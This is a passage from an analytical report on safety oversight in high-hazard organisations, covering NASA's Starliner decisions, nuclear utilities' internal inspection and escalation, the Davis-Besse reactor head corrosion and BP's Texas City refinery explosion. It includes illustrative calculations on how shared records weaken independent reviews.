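Engineers spent about two months testing and analysing the thrusters but could not quantify the risk that more would fail. NASA decided to leave the astronauts on the station and later bring them home in a Dragon capsule, built by Boeing's competitor SpaceX. Starliner landed without a crew. Most of its systems worked well during the descent, but another thruster failed, this time in the crew module, which the panel said would have significantly increased the danger to anyone aboard.

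The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said the technical authorities' experts had "an appropriate voice" in the decision. It added that NASA had presumed there was a risk and demanded proof that the return would be safe, which is what the Columbia investigators had wanted managers to do in 2003. This is fairly strong evidence, because panel members saw the process firsthand.

Refusing to return the crew on Starliner was also easier than usual. The astronauts had already completed the parts of the test that required a crew, the station could house them for longer, and a Dragon capsule could bring them home. Since delay would do little harm and the chance of a loss was unknown but worrying, even a manager focused on delivery might have chosen Dragon. The Administrator and his deputies were also following the discussions closely. The good outcome therefore doesn't prove that the technical authorities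 made the difference, though they may have.

### Starliner: the decisions before launch and after docking

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel was less satisfied with how decision-making authority was divided. A mission management meeting run by Boeing assessed the thruster data, and then a NASA-led board asked for further analysis, which left the relationship between the two unclear. Panel members had raised this problem before the flight, and NASA's leaders had assured them that everyone understood their responsibilities.

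They also could not tell how the decision had been made to waive a failure tolerance requirement for the crew module's thrusters, although ruling on waivers is the central job of a technical authority. Failure tolerance is the number of failures a system must survive and still do its job. The waiver apparently lacked the flight or test data to justify it. One of the thrusters then failed on the way home, though this does not show that the waiver caused the failure.

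NASA published its own investigation of Starliner's crewed flight in February 2026. Aerospace America reported the investigators' finding that NASA's wish to have two companies carrying astronauts had at times overridden technical concerns about Starliner. The investigators also found "overly risk-tolerant" leadership and a loss of trust between NASA and Boeing, according to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026). Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator after the flight, said that more than 30 launch attempts had built up schedule pressure and tired decision-makers. He blamed NASA as well as Boeing, telling reporters that Boeing had built Starliner but NASA had accepted it and launched two astronauts in it.

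The pressure for a second company is difficult for a separate authority to resist, because it came from NASA as a whole and not only from the managers of one programme. NASA had a good safety reason for wanting two companies, since it could still reach the station if one capsule had a fault. Starliner's astronauts came home in a Dragon partly because NASA had paid for two designs. An engineer who wanted to delay Starliner therefore had to argue against a policy that was meant to make spaceflight safer.

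The advisory panel was harsher in its next annual report, quoted in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. It criticised NASA for failing to declare a mishap or a "high-visibility close call", even though Starliner had partly lost control near the station. The panel said the lack of a declaration weakened the agency's ability to learn from the flight and spread responsibility for safety too thinly. It asked NASA to require prompt declarations whenever an anomaly affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft.

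NASA had already declared a close call in the Starliner programme in 2019, when an uncrewed capsule failed to reach the station, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. A declaration in 2024 would have moved the inquiry to the agency's safety office. NASA classed the crewed flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, in February 2026, about 20 months after the thrusters failed.

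The Columbia investigators had wanted the technical authority to make this kind of decision, but NASA gave its authorities only part of that power. Under the rules for close calls, senior leaders judge whether an event is important enough, and those leaders may have reasons to keep a troubled programme going as planned.

The panel also blamed the type of contract. NASA had bought Starliner's flights as a fixed-price service while Boeing was still developing the capsule. The panel thought this made NASA less forceful in asserting its responsibility for the crew and eroded its technical oversight. Weaker oversight also hampers technical authorities, who cannot judge an exception well without knowing the hardware. The panel recommended that future contracts give NASA as much access as its responsibility for risk requires.

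Isaacman has promised not to fly another crew on Starliner until engineers understand and correct the technical causes and fully qualify the propulsion system. Boeing said it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and changed its culture, KQ2 reported. In June 2026, NASA was still deciding when to fly the capsule without a crew, and Spaceflight Now's *NASA Boeing committed to Starliner 1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) reported that the flight could be up to a year away.

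### Money and staff

Independent funding protects the technical authorities from a programme manager's cuts, but not from cuts to the whole agency. NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22% of the total, according to the Government Accountability Office. The office reviewed 36 NASA projects, and 25 of them reported effects from the cuts.

These figures cover the whole agency and do not show how many engineers or safety specialists the technical authorities lost. But the authorities draw on the same centres and experienced people, so they probably lost staff too. According to NASA's summary of the advisory panel's 2025 report, the panel named technical authority, staffing, budgets and contracts among the connected causes of NASA's biggest challenges.

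Isaacman announced in February 2026 that hiring would resume, and NASA has started bringing some contractors' jobs back into the civil service. But the President's budget request for 2027 would cut the agency's funding by more than 20%.

The reorganisation of May 2026 made the associate administrator Chief Engineer as well, and it changed who oversees Starliner. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) reports that NASA placed the Commercial Crew programme in a new division for low Earth orbit under Dana Weigel, who had long managed the space station. Her division needs capsules to keep the station running, so it has a reason to want a second one in service. But it would also suffer badly if a capsule lost control beside the station, so she may be more cautious than a manager responsible only for the capsule.

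## Internal inspection and escalation at nuclear utilities

Nuclear utilities also employ people to watch their own plants, rate the problems they find, and take any that go unfixed to more senior managers. Ruling on waivers, as NASA's technical authorities do, would not be enough at a nuclear power station, because a reactor runs for months at a time and a pump can wear out or a maintenance team can skip a check without anyone asking for permission.

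### The American rule on quality assurance

US law requires part of this in Criterion I of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the federal licensing regulations for reactors (eCFR, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*). Under Criterion I, quality assurance staff make sure that the company has a quality programme and follows it. They also verify through checks, audits and inspections that people have done safety-related work correctly.

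These staff must have enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose or start solutions, and verify their implementation. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

Criterion I allows companies to organise quality assurance as they like, provided the staff have the required freedom and direct access to the managers they need. It does not specify a level of management, so a company could have quality assurance staff report to an executive who is also responsible for the plant's output, and argue that someone so senior will put safety first. It also does not list stopping work among the staff's powers.

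Quality assurance is narrower than independent oversight. An auditor might check that technicians followed the written procedure for testing a pump, while an oversight inspector would also ask whether the procedure is as good as those at the best plants. Selting (2018) draws this distinction in *Independent Oversight*, a guideline for the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), through which operators review one another's plants. He adds that many companies put both functions in the same department.

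### Plant inspectors, corporate oversight and the review board

The Safety Directors Forum, a group of senior safety executives in the UK nuclear industry, publishes a similar guide, *Independent Oversight* (2024). Neither guide is binding, and both leave the details to each company. A large operator that followed them would have roughly these three layers.

| | Inspectors at the plant | Corporate oversight department | Safety review board |
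|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The oversight function, preferably from outside the plant | The company, under a mandate that the chief executive or board chair endorses | The company, including the outside experts |
| Whom it reports to | The head of oversight, or the plant's most senior officer | The board or the most senior executives | The chief executive or chief nuclear officer |
| What it sees | Daily work, equipment, logs and meetings | Findings from all plants, and decisions at headquarters | Performance reports, serious events, long-term plans and the record of the oversight staff |
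| Can it stop work? | No, it advises | No, though managers may need its view before a restart | No, it advises |

The weakest arrangement in the table is a plant inspector who reports to the plant's most senior officer, because that officer normally answers for output as well as safety. The Safety Directors Forum wants companies to avoid such reporting lines wherever possible. In one of Selting's two model charts, a single head of oversight covers all the plants and can go directly to the board, so the managers under inspection cannot soften what the board hears.

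Under the British guide, inspectors may go anywhere, speak to anyone and look at anything, and they choose their own subjects. Managers who want to keep an area off limits need approval from the same level of the company that approved the mandate. Inspectors also attend management meetings as observers, but take no part in the decisions.

Internal inspectors are also expected to be considerate, so they usually send managers their questions in advance, agree the timing with them, and let them comment on the draft report. This probably wins cooperation, but the advance notice also gives a plant time to tidy up. The Safety Directors Forum warns that plants may gradually adapt to the questions they expect and leave other areas weak, so it wants inspectors to revise their question lists regularly.

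Staffing involves a similar compromise. Selting suggests moving experienced people from operations into oversight for two to four years, then back. They already know how a plant works and leave before they get too used to its faults. But an inspector who expects to return to operations may soon be working for someone she has criticised, which gives her a reason to be lenient. Selting tries to offset this by asking companies to value time in oversight when they choose senior managers.

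The review board brings in experience from elsewhere, but it relies heavily on other people's reports. The company also appoints the board's outside members. They don't run the plant or have careers at the company to protect, which helps them be independent, but a company that disliked hard questions could appoint people who seldom ask them.

### Who may stop the reactor

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's own safety body, set out the limits of oversight in *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004). The document followed the discovery in 2002 of corrosion in the reactor head at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that had internal oversight. INPO calls the line organisation, from the chief executive down, "the only source of direction". Under the principles, oversight groups and review boards supply information but must not dilute the line's authority.

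INPO gives stop authority to the plant's operators. When they face unexpected or uncertain conditions, they are supposed to put the plant in a safe state, and senior managers are supposed to back them. This makes sense in an emergency, because operators see the instruments first and should not get conflicting orders from two people.

It works less well for slow deterioration, which may never set off an alarm. The decision whether to shut down a reactor that seems to be running normally is then likely to go to managers who answer for the lost output. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 of revenue each day it is off.

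Oversight staff have more influence before a restart. Many plants have hold points, where work pauses until specified people have reviewed it. A company may ask its oversight staff for "concurrence" before it restarts a reactor after maintenance. The Safety Directors Forum describes concurrence as an independent view on whether the evidence supports the decision. The manager must consider that view but still makes the decision.

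The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) seems to want more. Its guide *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) tells ONR inspectors to look for arrangements that require oversight staff to agree before a plant returns to service. If a company applied this strictly, a manager could not restart the plant over their objection, much as a NASA programme cannot grant its own waiver. Once the plant is running, however, ONR asks only that oversight staff be able to advise a halt.

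If an inspector and a manager disagree at a strict hold point, the reactor stays off until the inspector is satisfied, whereas during operation it keeps running until the inspector persuades a manager to shut it down.

### How a finding reaches the board

Suppose an inspector watches technicians test an emergency diesel generator, which would power the cooling pumps if the plant lost its electricity supply. The generator fails to start. The technicians reset it, it starts on the second attempt, and they record a successful test.

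This could make the plant look much safer than it is. Suppose the records show one failed start in 100 when the true figure is four. If the plant has two such generators and they fail independently, the chance that neither starts is 16 in 10,000, not the 1 in 10,000 calculated from the records. The chance would be higher still if a single fault could stop both generators from starting.

The inspector tells the supervisor straight away and writes down what she saw and what it could lead to. Selting wants her to stick to facts that nobody can dispute. She then looks for a pattern, and he says four to six examples are usually enough. She compares the control-room log with the test records and finds four more failed starts that nobody recorded. She asks the technicians why, and they say they thought only the final result counted.

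Next she rates the finding. The Safety Directors Forum offers a three-level scale:

- An **issue** is a significant risk or breach that needs corrective action.
- An **observation** is a decline in performance or an area that could improve.
- A **comment** is a minor point, or a possible improvement to work that is already acceptable.

Five unrecorded failures of emergency equipment would count as an issue and go into the corrective action programme, the plant's system for tracking problems and repairs. The maintenance manager chooses the remedy, and the inspector stays out of that choice because she will later have to judge whether the remedy worked.

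Selting suggests that oversight staff finish reviewing the plant's first response within 90 days of the report. If she filed it on 1 March, she has until 30 May. The manager has reminded the technicians to record every attempt and wants to close the case. But closing it requires evidence that the problem has stopped, and she has just found a sixth unrecorded failure.

The oversight function sends the manager a formal letter asking for a plan of action, which the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) calls "elevation". If the answer is inadequate, the oversight function writes to the chief nuclear officer, the executive in charge of nuclear safety, and then to the chief executive. WANO uses "escalation" only for these later letters. The two sides agree in advance on what would close the matter.

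If the manager and the chief nuclear officer each had 30 days to respond, the chief executive would not get the case until 150 days after the original report, and the reactor could have been running throughout. For this reason, a serious finding can skip the early steps and go directly to the chief nuclear officer or chief executive. The inspector's rating therefore affects how quickly senior managers hear of the problem.

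The formal letters go no higher than the chief executive. The board normally learns about the problem from regular oversight reports, and the Safety Directors Forum recommends analysing findings at least every three months. The Forum also says that oversight staff may take a significant concern directly to the chief executive or a nominated board member if they cannot resolve it through the usual chain, though it expects this to be very rare. If the chief executive sided with the plant's managers, the head of oversight would have to be willing to contradict the chief executive in front of the board.

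ONR suggests a useful additional requirement that management reply formally to any letter of safety concern from oversight staff and record its reasons if it decides not to act. This would be similar to NASA's formal dissent, and if the generator later fails, there will be a record of who decided to wait.

### Britain, France and Japan

In Britain, Licence Condition 13 legally requires a nuclear operator to refer safety matters to a review committee for advice, and at least one member independent of the operator's operations must attend every meeting. ONR also wants someone on the company's board to speak independently for nuclear safety, ideally a dedicated safety director, and wants non-executive directors to be able to commission their own advice.

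ONR tells its inspectors to look for a clear separation between staff who advise on safety and staff who challenge managers' plans, if necessary in different departments. An adviser who has helped managers design a plan may have a stake in it, which makes her a poor choice to judge it afterwards.

British operators have a practical reason to maintain good internal oversight: when ONR trusts it, ONR can direct its own inspectors elsewhere. The Safety Directors Forum lists this among the benefits of good oversight. The arrangement saves effort on both sides, but a mistake about the quality of internal oversight could weaken both the company's checks and ONR's.

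Électricité de France (EDF), which runs France's nuclear power stations, has an inspector general for nuclear safety and radiation protection who reports to the chairman and chief executive rather than to the managers of the nuclear fleet. The inspector general publishes an annual report, which makes criticism harder to suppress. But the chairman is also responsible for EDF's output and finances, so the inspector general is in a similar position to NASA's technical authorities, who can raise concerns with the agency's leaders but cannot control the decision.

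TEPCO created its Nuclear Safety Oversight Office in 2013, after the Fukushima accident. Takashi Sato, a former head of the office, said in WANO's *TEPCO strengthens its independent nuclear safety oversight* that its work covered the decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini and the restart of Kashiwazaki Kariwa. Some decisions had no precedent, and Sato thought his staff needed to be "intrusive" about those while still watching routine operations and maintenance.

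The office assessed itself against the WANO guideline and found gaps in its training and in the quality of its reports. This is mildly encouraging, since an office that existed only for show would have little reason to look for its own faults. But the account comes from the office's former head, on the website of the organisation whose guideline he is praising, and Selting thanks two TEPCO employees for helping to produce that guideline. The account also provides little evidence about whether TEPCO's managers changed their decisions.

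### Measuring whether oversight works

Sato called measuring the effectiveness of oversight "very challenging", and the limits of the available measures support his view. The Safety Directors Forum proposes more than a dozen, several of which track activity, such as the share of oversight posts filled, the share of planned assessments completed, and the time inspectors spend out of the office. A company needs this information, but it could score well on all of these activity measures and still miss a serious fault.

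Other measures are ambiguous. The forum says that if inspectors are competent and the company has a healthy attitude to oversight, managers should reject almost no findings and almost none should need escalation. But Selting lists a lack of disagreement and a failure to escalate unresolved issues among the warning signs of weak oversight. A plant may have no escalations because its managers are responsive or because its inspectors are timid. The number of escalations would be a particularly bad target, because inspectors can always reduce it to zero by dropping unresolved findings.

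Both guides also recommend counting missed opportunities, meaning problems that regulators or other outsiders found and internal oversight did not. This seems to be the most informative measure, though it is more useful as a proportion than as a count. Suppose the regulator finds 20 problems at a plant, and internal inspectors had already found 12 of them. This suggests that internal oversight catches about 60% of problems, whereas a count of eight misses might look good or bad depending on what the company expected.

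The company can also estimate how many problems remain undiscovered. If its inspectors found 40 problems, and that was 60% of all the problems there, the plant had about 67. The inspectors and the regulator found 48 between them, so about 19 remain.

This estimate assumes that the two groups search independently. But they may look in the same places, and the British guide encourages them to share information and inspect jointly. They would then tend to find and miss the same problems, so the true number of undiscovered problems would be higher than 19.

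Companies can also ask outsiders to assess their oversight function. In Britain, teams from several nuclear companies do this through "peer assists". The company that receives one usually leads the next. Visitors know the work well and can compare it with their own, but those who expect a return visit may soften their criticism.

### The efficiency bulletins of 2016

All these layers cost money and take up the time of the people who run the plant. In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, included oversight in a series of "efficiency bulletins" to its members.

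One bulletin, *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee*, dealt with the American equivalent of the safety review board. NEI proposed first removing the formal licensing requirement for the committee. In two later phases, companies would scale the committee to what they needed to meet INPO's objective for corporate independent oversight. NEI said this would let companies plan and target the committee's work more effectively. Another bulletin, *Optimized Corporate Oversight and Assessment*, gave companies a method for removing redundant oversight by headquarters and plants while keeping the "optimum level of outside perspective" at each level.

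There is a reasonable case for reducing the burden of reviews. Within a few months, the same maintenance team might face a quality assurance audit, a visit from the plant's oversight inspectors, a corporate assessment, an INPO review and a federal inspection. Each one takes people away from maintenance. Selting worries about "assessment fatigue" and asks quality assurance and oversight staff to coordinate their plans. A review committee that must read a fixed list of documents may also have less time for the plant's worst problem.

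But some of the duplication is deliberate. ONR wants independent challenge to duplicate existing checks, to an extent that depends on the hazard's severity. Selting explains that different people using different methods are less likely to share a blind spot.

A company loses more by cutting a layer of oversight if that layer was independent of the others. Suppose two layers each miss 30% of serious problems. If they work independently, only 9% of problems get past both, and removing one layer raises this to 30%. Now suppose the second layer relies mostly on the first layer's reports, and so misses 90% of whatever the first layer missed. Together they miss 27%, and removing the second layer raises this only to 30%.

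Companies should therefore check where each group gets its evidence before deciding that two reviews of the same subject are redundant. An off-site committee that only reads summaries from the plant may add very little, but one whose members walk around the plant and talk to technicians may be worth keeping even if it covers the same subjects as an audit. NEI's concern for outside perspective gives some support to this approach, but managers looking for savings know what a review costs and can only guess what a cancelled review would have found.

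Once the committee is out of the licence, the federal regulator can also no longer enforce it as a licence requirement, and INPO's objectives come from a body that the industry runs. INPO may hold companies to a high standard, but a utility short of money will find it easier to cut back a committee that its licence no longer requires.

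## Davis-Besse: reactor head corrosion despite internal oversight

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Oak Harbor, Ohio, found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner liner still held in the high-pressure cooling water. In the years before, quality auditors, safety engineers, a company review board, outside reviewers and federal inspectors had all checked the plant. Several of them had noticed signs of a leak, but none had realised it was corroding the lid.

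### Six years of warning signs

Operators of this type of reactor dissolve boric acid in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. Control rods enter the reactor vessel through alloy tubes, called nozzles, in its steel lid (the head). If a nozzle cracks, water escapes, turns to steam and leaves boric acid crystals behind. The crystals do little damage to steel while dry, but wet boric acid can corrode it quickly.

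Engineers had known about the danger for years. In 1993, a group of companies with similar reactors assessed it for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American plants. They predicted, and the NRC agreed, that a head could corrode for six years before breaching engineering limits and that routine inspections would find the leak well before then.

NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* cites tests on leaking nozzles that pointed to corrosion of around four inches a year. At that rate, acid would get through Davis-Besse's 6.63-inch-thick head in about 20 months, and the plant shut down for refuelling only every two years.

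Plant staff found boric acid on the reactor head in 1996, 1998 and 2000. They had to inspect and clean the head through small drainage holes in the structure around it. In 1990 the plant had proposed cutting larger openings, but managers cancelled the work in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then put it off at least 11 times, mainly because of the cost.

In 1998, boric acid corroded three nuts on a valve elsewhere in the cooling system, dissolving one completely and 93% of another. The company then trained staff to recognise red or brown deposits as a sign of corroding steel, and included a question about this in the test. Some of the staff who took the training still did not understand what the deposits meant.

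Later that year, airborne boric acid began clogging the air coolers in the reactor building, and staff cleaned them 17 times by May 1999. The company blamed a recent change to some valve piping, which was plausible. But after workers reversed the change, the leak shrank but did not stop, and the coolers needed another 11 cleanings by February 2002. Staff normally replaced the filters on a radiation monitor once a month, but now they sometimes had to replace them daily. In May 1999 the filters started to collect a reddish-brown material, which a laboratory identified as iron oxide, probably from a very small steam leak.

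During the refuelling shutdown of 2000, staff saw red, lava-like acid coming out of the drainage holes. They began washing the reactor head, but a day later the cleaning equipment was gone, and nobody had consulted the engineer leading the work. The head went back onto the reactor on schedule, although some managers knew it still had acid on it.

### The dispute over the shutdown date

In spring 2001, the Oconee plant found cracks running around several nozzles on a reactor of the same make as Davis-Besse's. These cracks are especially dangerous because they can break a nozzle off. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in spring 2002. By the end of November, operators had found nozzle cracks in all the other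 reactors of that make.

The NRC prepared an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. After FENOC supplied more information, the agency let the reactor run 47 days longer, until 16 February, with some extra precautions. *Nuclear Regulation* (GAO, 2004), a report by Congress's auditors, criticised this decision as lacking credibility. It found that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and, even so, exceeded the level the agency normally accepts. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of the audit lacked balance.

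After the shutdown, technicians found cracked nozzles and began repairing them. One nozzle tipped sideways, which should have been impossible with more than six inches of steel around it. Next to it, staff found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went all the way through the steel.

The stainless steel liner had been holding back water at about 2,150 pounds per square inch. The campaign group NIRS gives its thickness as 3/16 of an inch, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International as about a quarter of an inch, and NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) as 3/8 of an inch. By any of these figures, at least 94% of the steel at that spot had corroded away. The liner was meant to prevent corrosion, not to carry the load, and in September 2002 FENOC found a crack in it.

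The NRC maintains in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* that a burst liner would have been no worse than a same-sized break in a cooling pipe, an accident every plant analyses in advance. The reactor would still have been losing cooling water and relying on its emergency systems.

### What each layer of oversight saw

In 1999, quality assurance warned senior managers that the plant investigated problems poorly, that problems kept recurring and that nobody was tracking trends. All of this applied to the leak. Lew Myers, who became FENOC's chief operating officer after the cavity was found, admitted in August 2002 that "as a senior team we didn't do much with that", according to an NRC meeting transcript (2002).

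A year after that warning, the department's audit of the 2000 shutdown gave false reassurance by praising the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in making sure the head was thoroughly cleaned. The auditors told the NRC task force that they had relied on a condition report, the form on which staff record a problem and what they did about it. They had not looked at the head, watched the cleaning or viewed the videotapes.

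The plant also had an independent safety engineering group, set up after a loss of backup cooling water in 1985. It reviewed the search for the leak in 1999 and judged the plant's response appropriate overall, though it criticised weak ownership of the leak procedure. The next search was less thorough. Shortly before the 2000 shutdown, managers asked the group whether installing the new access openings could wait for another two refuelling cycles. The group asked whether it could be done sooner, but agreed to the delay. FENOC disbanded the group in 2000 and gave its duties to quality assurance.

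FENOC exercised little corporate oversight of its three nuclear stations, and its procedures left each a lot of freedom in reviewing its own problem reports. The review board at Beaver Valley met weekly and read many of the routine reports. The one at Davis-Besse met about once a month and concentrated on the serious reports, so it was likely to miss significant problems that the plant had wrongly classed as routine. The other two stations also had a board that checked engineering documents, but FENOC did not introduce one at Davis-Besse until 2002.

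The company's nuclear review board noted in 2001 that an active leak was clogging the air coolers, but plant staff already knew this. Staff inspected and cleaned the reactor head during refuelling, but Myers said the board did not usually visit then because everyone was too busy.

Some outside reviewers noted the history of leaks and the corroded nuts but did not connect them with the other signs. In a confidential report to plant operators after the discovery, INPO, the industry's safety body, blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem. The report became public only through a leak to the New York Times (Ideastream Public Media, 2002).

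The NRC was completely separate from the company but did not do much better. Its senior resident inspector at the plant learned of the deposits in 2000 but neither told his supervisor nor followed them up. Another NRC inspector read a condition report about acid on the head and accepted the plant's response. GAO concluded that the agency should have prevented the corrosion, and that its inspectors had not recognised the importance of the signs or fully reported them.

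### Reviewers who share a record

The quality auditors and the second NRC inspector both relied on condition reports that plant staff had written. A short formula shows how much this kind of overlap weakens a second review. Suppose two reviewers each miss a fault with probability m, and their misses have correlation r. If r is 0, they miss faults independently, and if r is 1, they always miss the same ones. The chance that both miss a fault is

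m² + r × m(1 − m).

The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss a fault if their misses are independent, and the second is the extra chance because their misses tend to coincide. If each misses 20% of faults, both miss 4% when r is 0 and 12% when r is 0.5.

A shared record can produce this correlation. Suppose a condition report omits the fault one time in nine, and everyone who relies on the report then misses it. When the report describes the fault, each reader independently overlooks it 10% of the time. Each reader then misses 20% of faults overall, and two readers both miss 12%. The last row of the table adds someone who inspects the head without using the report and also misses 20% of faults.

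| Reviewers | Chance that all of them miss the fault |
|---|---|
| Two who work independently | 4% |
| Two who read the same report | 12% |
| Three who read the same report | 11.2% |
| Two who read the same report and one who inspects the head | 2.4% |

Adding a third reader or making the first two more careful would bring almost no improvement. Even if each of the two overlooked only 5% of what the report described, both would still miss 11.3% of faults.

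These figures are only illustrative, and looking at the head is less independent than the last row assumes, because people who don't rely on the same record can still share a mistaken belief. Many at Davis-Besse thought the acid had dripped from leaking joints above the head, and that the head's heat kept it dry and therefore harmless. They also expected older plants to find nozzle cracks first. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC called this attitude "complete denial".

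### Penalties, changes and the restart

The NRC fined FENOC's parent company, FirstEnergy, more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The plant stayed shut for about two years while FENOC replaced the head and tried to change how it managed safety.

FENOC created the post of vice-president of oversight, which reported to the company's president and directly to its board. It replaced most of the plant's senior managers and set up a panel, mainly of outside experts, to review whether the plant was ready to restart. It also considered bringing members of the nuclear review board to the plant during refuelling, which would have let them see the reactor head for themselves.

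Staff surveys in FENOC's *Davis-Besse Management and Human Performance Improvement Plan* (2002) show that a high score can be misleading. In January 2002, when the plant was almost certainly running with a hole in the reactor head, 92% of respondents felt free to approach managers with nuclear or quality concerns. By August this had fallen to 80%. On a new question that month, only 39% agreed that managers cared more about finding and fixing such concerns than about cost and schedule.

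Evidence on the reforms is mixed. In March 2004, shortly before the restart, NRC inspectors reported that FENOC's quality staff had found problems similar to those the inspectors had found, but that the company had not resolved them promptly or effectively (NRC, 2004). Oversight seems to have become better at finding faults, but managers were still slow to fix them.

After an independent assessment of the plant's safety culture in December 2004, FENOC again made it a priority to put safety before schedule, this time for a shutdown in 2005. It planned to survey employees afterwards to see whether they had noticed a difference, which shows that it did not regard the problem as solved.

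### Reporting lines, competence or access to facts

In *Root Cause Analysis of the Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (2002), FENOC's engineers first blamed the corrosion on inadequate inspection of the head. Three months later, the company's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002) put more weight on managers who focused on production and did the minimum that regulations required. The plant's budgets are consistent with this. Between 1991 and 2001, the number of engineers fell from 218 to 123, and spending on engineering fell by almost 60% after inflation. But a focus on production explains the managers' behaviour better than it explains why the people checking them found so few problems.

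Reporting lines explain less of the failure than any other factor. The safety engineering group originally reported to the manager of nuclear engineering. In 1993 it moved to the director of nuclear assurance, which should have made it more independent, but it still agreed to delay the access openings. The NRC's inspectors, who did not answer to FENOC, also missed the corrosion. A direct line to the board might have helped in 1999, because directors could have asked what managers were doing about the auditors' warnings, but in 2000 the board would have received a report praising the cleaning.

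Gaps in competence explain more of the failure. Of the 21 engineers responsible for plant systems, 11 had less than three years' experience in such work, and three different people were in charge of the reactor cooling system between 1995 and 2002. Most of the engineers and managers the NRC interviewed knew little about the 1993 predictions. In May 2001, a Davis-Besse engineer told an industry workshop about the corroded valve and ended with the slide "May your boric acid always be white!" At least one person at the plant therefore knew what red deposits could mean, but that did not lead anyone to check the steel under the ones on the reactor head.

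Oversight failed mostly because the people responsible for it lacked facts about the condition of the reactor head. Managers had put off adding the openings that would have let people see the head properly, and they stopped the cleaning before it exposed the metal. The auditors relied on the paperwork, although they could have asked to watch the cleaning or see the videotapes. They could then have seen that acid remained on the head, even without knowing anything about corrosion.

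An accurate audit might not have been enough, since some managers already knew the cleaning was incomplete and restarted the reactor anyway. The auditors would also have needed the power to delay the restart until the head was clean.

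## Information that reaches the board: Texas City and the Baker Panel

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 contract workers and injured 180 other people. A refinery business plan dated eight days earlier included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Many BP managers had the relevant facts, unlike the people checking the Davis-Besse plant, who lacked facts about the reactor head. But BP's safety reports to its board left out the refinery's three major accidents of 2004.

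### What failed on the day

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives the fullest account of the explosion. Workers restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours while the outlet valve stayed closed. The level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet. Just after 1 p.m., it showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the true depth was 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound.

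The tower overflowed into a drum with a stack open to the air. Liquid shot out of the top of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

Managers already knew that the gauge was faulty. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and operators had not reported it. In 2002, BP engineers had proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour, but the company chose a cheaper option.

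### How a 25% cut reached the refinery

BP acquired the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco at the end of 1998. In 1999, BP's chief executive told business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of refining and marketing told his refining executives to treat this as a directive. One refinery leader thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make it in full. Texas City's managers reduced fixed costs by 23% in a year, with cuts to inspection staff, training courses and fire drills.

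In 2002, a new site director ordered a study of the refinery. The study warned of a possible major accident, citing more than 80 leaks of oil or gas in two years. Executives in London received a copy. A follow-up report linked the refinery's condition to a decade of lower maintenance spending. That October, the vice-president for refining told unit leaders that the business was in financial "crisis mode".

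Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went to dealing with breakdowns. In late 2004, a year when Texas City made more than $1 billion in profit, refining executives asked for another 25% cut. The refinery's leader objected and won back less than half of it.

The chief executive ordered a 25% budget cut and left the refinery's managers to choose which inspectors and fire drills to lose, so nobody had to decide whether the refinery would still be safe afterwards. At NASA, an engineer who wants to fly a weak bracket must ask for a waiver, but managers at Texas City could weaken many safeguards at once through the budget without asking anyone to accept a particular risk.

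### Safety staff inside the business unit

Amoco had run a central process safety group under a senior vice-president. After BP and Amoco merged, BP broke up this group and gave most safety work to its business units, which were largely self-contained and each had their own leader. Texas City's process safety group consisted of a manager and four coordinators in the refinery's safety department. They oversaw the review of 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant each year.

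Audits also depended on the refinery's managers. Teams from other BP sites audited process safety there in 2001 and 2004. Each team had a week and mostly checked management systems rather than what people did. The 2004 team noted that design records for many relief valves had been missing for about ten years. The refinery's leaders and staff received the findings and drew up the plan to correct them.

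BP's policy required the leader of each business unit to report on safety every year to the group chief executive. In practice, head-office staff merged the refineries' reports into one for refining and marketing, and then into one for the whole company.

| Level | What reached it through reports and briefings |
|---|---|
| Refinery managers | Rising leaks, overdue safety actions, and a survey that found exceptional fear of a catastrophe |
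| Refining executives | The 2002 study, the accidents of 2004, and a briefing in February 2005 on the refinery's condition and budget |
| Group chief executive | A combined report that praised "real advancements" in safety and omitted the accidents of 2004 |
| Board committee on ethics and environment | A company-wide report that also omitted them |

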